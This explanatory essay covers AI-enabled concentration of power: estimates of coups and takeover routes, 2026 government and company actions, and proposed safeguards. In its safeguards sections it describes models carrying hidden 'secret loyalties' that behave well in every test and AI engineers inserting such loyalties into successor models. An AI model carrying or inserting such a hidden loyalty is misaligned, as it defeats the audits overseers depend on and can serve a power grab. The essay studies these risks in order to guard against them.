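People could also lose their influence gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people largely because they needed people to take part. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to care about its citizens. Companies that gained from automation could use the profits to push laws and public opinion towards more automation, and anyone who held back would lose out to competitors.

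This argument concerns the influence of people in general, and the outcome could be control by a small group or by no human at all. Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, made a more specific version of the argument in a podcast episode presented by Qureshi. She said that an elite with vast AI workforces might get around today's checks and balances, which evolved to work at human speed. Elections would continue but might stop mattering. A court that needs a year to hear a case would struggle to restrain an organisation that can make a year's worth of decisions in a day.

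Competition between AI companies would not necessarily prevent power from becoming concentrated. The LessWrong post on the coordination problem notes that workers receive about 55 percent of national income, a share that would fall if AI replaced them, whichever company came out ahead. The gains would go to the owners of capital, who are far fewer than workers. But these owners still number in the millions and have different interests, so this shift alone would not put a handful of people in charge.

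### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post published in Forethought's newsletter in November, estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. If there is only a 50 percent chance that both assumptions hold, this scenario contributes about 11.5 percentage points to the overall chance of such an outcome.

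More than half of the 23 percent involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent. According to nonplus, the main obstacle for these leaders is their own government, which could notice a company's growing power and step in.

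These figures are one person's judgements. According to nonplus, the ranges are wide, and the totals combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Breaking a question into smaller parts can expose a bad assumption, but it adds no data, and there are no past cases to check the result against.

Someone could reasonably consider the company figure too low. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whoever controls a superintelligence can defeat any opposition, including the state. In its example, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA builds the first one and the head of the project decides to take power. If nobody could stop that person, a chief executive in the same position could take power too. The argument is strong only if the AI can already defeat an army by the time anyone objects. Until it can,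 the government can still send police, cut off the electricity or seize the data centre.

The figure could also be too high. Companies might stay level with one another, institutions might adopt AI slowly, and the officials and executives who hold power today would resist losing it. However, the obstacle that nonplus relies on, a watchful government, is uncertain. It fails if officials do not understand what a company has built or have come to depend on it, which is Cotra's concern, or if the head of government is one of the people trying to take power.

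### Companies and the US government in 2026

No company had a monopoly on the best AI in late 2026. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Astra was three points behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Governments and other customers could still switch from one developer to the other.

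These indexes mostly compare released models, while Cotra's argument depends on the models companies have internally, which can differ. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily tell which company has the best unreleased model, or by how much.

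There are also signs that AI is starting to speed up AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. This share is still far from producing an explosion, because even if AI finished that quarter of the work instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast with people doing the rest at their old speed. A three-month lead would then be worth about four months of ordinary progress. The rise since February is more striking than the level, because the remaining human work would slow research less and less if the trend continued.

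In a revised filing for its share offering, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI #193*, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Hashim and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had published similar but less alarming evidence, and that some people expected AI to train a more powerful successor on its own as early as the summer of 2027. If several companies reach that point together, the leader may not get much further ahead. Cotra's scenario becomes more likely if one company gets there months earlier and the others cannot copy what it did.

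In June 2026 the US government showed that it could overrule a leading developer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that these events had in practice created a licensing system.

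This supports the lower estimate for company leaders acting alone, since Anthropic complied despite being one of the strongest AI companies in the world. But officials could easily see that Anthropic's models existed, and the government did not need them for its own defence. In Cotra's scenario, it would depend on the company's models. A company that kept its best model to itself would also be harder to stop. The episode gives some support to Linch's prediction too, because a government that can decide which models a company may offer is already part of the way to controlling them. A president who wanted to misuse AI could start from powers like these without having to defeat the company first.

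## What could prevent a dangerous imbalance, and what had been tried by 2026?

A safeguard against a power imbalance has to restrain whoever is about to become the most powerful, and by then that party may be strong enough to ignore the safeguard. This problem is hardest with countries, because no court or police force has power over them.

### Promises between rival states

Karnofsky imagined two evenly matched rivals agreeing in advance to share resources and territory. Suppose they promise to split 100 units of future wealth equally, but one later becomes strong enough to end up with 90 by fighting, even after its losses. It would gain 40 units by breaking the promise. The deal is safe only if doing so would bring a penalty of more than 40 units, and the other rival is now too weak to impose one.

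In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a one-sided promise by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. They call such a threat "trampling". They think it far from clear that AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, but a rival might start a war just because it feared one. The promise would therefore serve American interests, since a war with a near-equal would do great harm even to the winner. There is a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

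A government can make a promise more believable by exposing itself to a penalty for breaking it, for example by announcing the promise publicly so that voters and allies would hold a breach against it. Patell and Guest see two problems with this. First, a penalty that looks large today could look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then attack. American voters might not object if their country gained from the breach. Second, intentions change. A sincere president may leave office, and even one who stays might be tempted once domination becomes possible.

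Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to trample anyone afterwards. These include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for AI models and using hardware to block certain AI capabilities. Their more speculative ideas depend partly on technology that does not exist yet.

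Restraint might work even if it doesn't fully convince a rival. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample others. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it come true. It would put the danger at 12.5 percent. A promise that halved only the last figure would reduce the danger to about 6 percent, which might be low enough to make a preventive war seem unwise. A promise would do much less to reassure a rival that was sure of all three.

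Governments had done little along these lines by December 2026. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either country may do with a lead, and either government could stop using it.

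### Safeguards within a country

A country has laws and institutions that can hold people to their promises, at least while those institutions still work. Forethought recommends a long list of safeguards against AI-enabled coups, but most of them depend on people who could also remove them:

| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that follows the law and refuses to help with coups | Executives, officials and heads of state | The developer, by retraining the AI, or a government that changes the law |
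| Audits for secret loyalties | Company leaders, staff and foreign agents | A developer that limits what auditors can see |
| Security that also applies to senior executives | Company leaders | Executives, if the security staff cooperate |
| Several independent suppliers of military AI | Any single company | The government, by giving one company all the contracts |
| A limit on how many military AI systems one person can direct | Heads of state and commanders | A head of state, if the army and legislature go along |

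Law-following AI would replace some of the protection that comes from soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, but obeying the law is not always enough. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, and its managers reject further ethical limits because those limits would reduce productivity. The AI then carries out orders that are unethical but legal, which could include putting a secret loyalty into the next model. Forethought therefore wants an explicit rule that AI systems must refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone bypass security.

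An auditor would look for secret loyalties in the training data and code as well as the model itself, since a model with a secret loyalty might behave well in every test. Using several suppliers would limit the damage if an auditor missed one, because a loyalty hidden in one company's systems would affect only part of the army. The other systems would still have to be strong enough to stop the compromised ones.

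Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. But no leader could remove all of them alone, and someone who never sees an easy opportunity to seize power may never try. Powerful people also have a reason to agree to limits early, while none of them knows who would otherwise end up with the most power.

The most developed of these safeguards is the published set of rules that a company trains its models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude has a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. OpenAI revised its rules in October 2026 and described the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The rules now follow five values, including human agency, but they rest on faithfulness to human intent within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Much therefore depends on whose intent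 the model serves. Either company can also rewrite its rules and train the next model differently.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) praises the section in Claude's constitution but thinks that relying on a model's character to prevent a power grab is "doomed to fail". An AI system on a classified network cannot read the news or talk to a neighbour, so it may not know that its task is part of a plot. Armies will also want systems that follow predictable rules and rarely refuse. Barak also does not want an AI that leaks state secrets whenever it thinks this is right, because he considers it undemocratic for companies to build that power into their systems.

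He would rather use AI to watch the government. An AI monitor can read every document, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so it could safely see more secrets than a human inspector. Legislatures, courts, journalists and citizens would need strong AI of their own to keep up with an executive branch that used it. These measures would restrain heads of state as well as companies, but someone has to choose the monitors and act on what they find, and a president who controlled both steps would face little restraint.

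Cotra suggests two legal requirements for companies. They would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this. They would also have to offer everyone the chance to buy any model they use internally. The leading company could then not keep a superhuman workforce to itself, though it could still run more copies than its customers if it owned the most chips. Someone outside the company would have to check that it followed both rules, because it could otherwise hide its best model.

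Anthropic has since moved away from the idea of selling everything it uses. In November 2026, according to Amodei, it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. After that, its researchers could use a model that the public could not buy.

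### Wide access or tight control?

Anthropic paused those releases to prevent misuse, but such a pause also leaves the strongest AI in fewer hands. Many of the safeguards involve this conflict. Karnofsky's 2023 essay on Cold Takes cited a warning from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that home biology tools might let anyone with basic training kill millions. Karnofsky concluded that AI could also be dangerous if it spread too widely and quickly, before anyone had assessed the risks.

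Competition between developers creates a similar difficulty. If several companies stay evenly matched, none can dominate, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. A company with a six-month lead can spend three months testing a model and still be ahead, while one with a two-week lead would fall behind if it did the same. Cotra also doubts that anyone could deliberately keep companies evenly matched with much precision.

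Barak wants wide access to AI with narrow restrictions, each aimed at a specific, measurable risk. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because even a small hospital could use it to install updates and watch its network around the clock. He is less sure about biological weapons, and accepts that models should refuse some questions about them. He sees this as only a temporary delay, since freely available models keep improving, and thinks governments should use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks early and speed up vaccines.

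Barak also argues that if a company trusts a model enough to use it for national security or to train the next model, it should be able to make it safe enough for the public. A spy who tried to misuse a public model would have to worry that the model might refuse and that the company was watching. Barak grants that a public model faces different attacks, but thinks a closed setting can hide failures that millions of users would notice. That argument is more convincing for software flaws, which a company can fix after someone finds them, than for a pathogen that has already spread. Barak works at OpenAI, which sells such models, though he was giving his own opinion.

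His essay also describes how broad restrictions could go wrong. In its scenario, a terrorist attack that used AI leads the US government to reserve all new models for the companies' own research and the security agencies. China responds with a secret programme. Each side then hears rumours about the other's progress, until one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. Barak offers this only as an illustration, but it suggests that one country's safety measure can look to another like preparation for war.

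### What the US government and companies agreed in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top AI models up to 30 days before release. It focuses on national security and cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency is to develop classified tests of what the models can do. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, but the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models that month suggested that companies had limited freedom to refuse the government.

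The framework gives officials some warning before a company releases a dangerous model. But the 30-day period depends on a release date, so it would never start for a company that didn't plan to release its best model, which is the kind of company Cotra worries about most. The framework also gives more power to the executive branch, which sees the models before Congress or the public does. In early November, outsiders still could not learn how the framework worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A president could change or drop the framework with another order.

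On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. It contained four voluntary steps, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies would adopt internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. They would also name a team to prevent their AI from breaking into other systems (Görgen, 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*).

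Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* reports that it is not legally enforceable. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company. The accord mainly addresses safety. An auditor might find an attempt to build a secret loyalty into a company's AI, but would report it to that company's board. That could stop a rogue employee, or even a chief executive with an independent board, but not a chief executive whose board supported the attempt.

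Companies were also planning to write more of the rules themselves. Görgen writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July to create a standards body, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the public should let the industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Rules that the leading companies write for everyone could make AI safer but also protect those companies from new competitors.

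Outside evaluators who work inside the companies are a more promising check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October, Anthropic gave this access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its post *An update on independent evaluators*.

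OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask for delays. These evaluators are there to assess safety, but they come closest to the independent verification that Cotra's proposals need. Someone who can inspect the training process might find a secret loyalty or a hidden model. However, both companies let the evaluators in voluntarily, and without a law they could later restrict what the evaluators see.

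### Proposals to slow down or set limits

On 30 November, Amodei proposed that US legislation should require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He said it should also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and should slow the development of the most capable models. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports Amodei's view that individual US states should be free to go further and that companies should remain liable for harm. Both provisions matter for power as well as safety, because state governments and courts could still act if the federal government or a company tried to avoid scrutiny.

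Amodei proposes a speed limit on AI research for safety, but it would also reduce the advantage from any given lead. If a law kept research to twice today's pace, a three-month lead would amount to only six months of progress at today's pace. The limit would restrain the leading company most, but only if inspectors could measure the speed of research and the law covered every serious competitor.

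Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. By Karnofsky's test, the delay still counts in Anthropic's favour, since the company gave up some of its chance of leading. But competitors are free to use the delay to overtake it.

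On the same day, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards before each step up in ability. A shared limit could also prevent imbalances, because a company that reached it would have to stop while the others caught up. But any company that secretly exceeded the limit would gain a large advantage over those that kept to it.

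Everyone would therefore need a reliable way to measure a model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that companies could easily game perplexity and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. A company could keep its perplexity score within the limit while making the model more capable through other kinds of training. The proposal was days old, and the companies had not settled on a measure.

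### Should democracies keep a lead?

Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He argues that US companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than six to 12 months. He expects Chinese projects would take the safety risks American companies were trying to avoid if they got ahead. Even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies should lead so that they can shape the rules for AI, and sees their advantage in computing power as the main reason they can lead.

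Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI means. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories. Drones need minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply lines, so having a better model does not guarantee winning a war. This is a good objection to treating every change in a ranking as a threat. The objection is weaker if AI research speeds up enough that a lead in models soon becomes a lead in robots and weapons.

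Bauschard also doubts that an overwhelming American lead would make anyone safer. China's leaders could see their chance to act disappearing, and might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects while they still could. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety but keep restricting its access to chips. Such coordination could prevent accidents, but China would still not know what the United States intended to do with its lead.

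Lifland argues that the lead is too short for Amodei's plan, because making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then push hard for an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. In Patell and Guest's terms, such a pause would be a costly signal, because the United States would give up part of its lead. But it would show only the current government's intentions, and the next government could start racing again.
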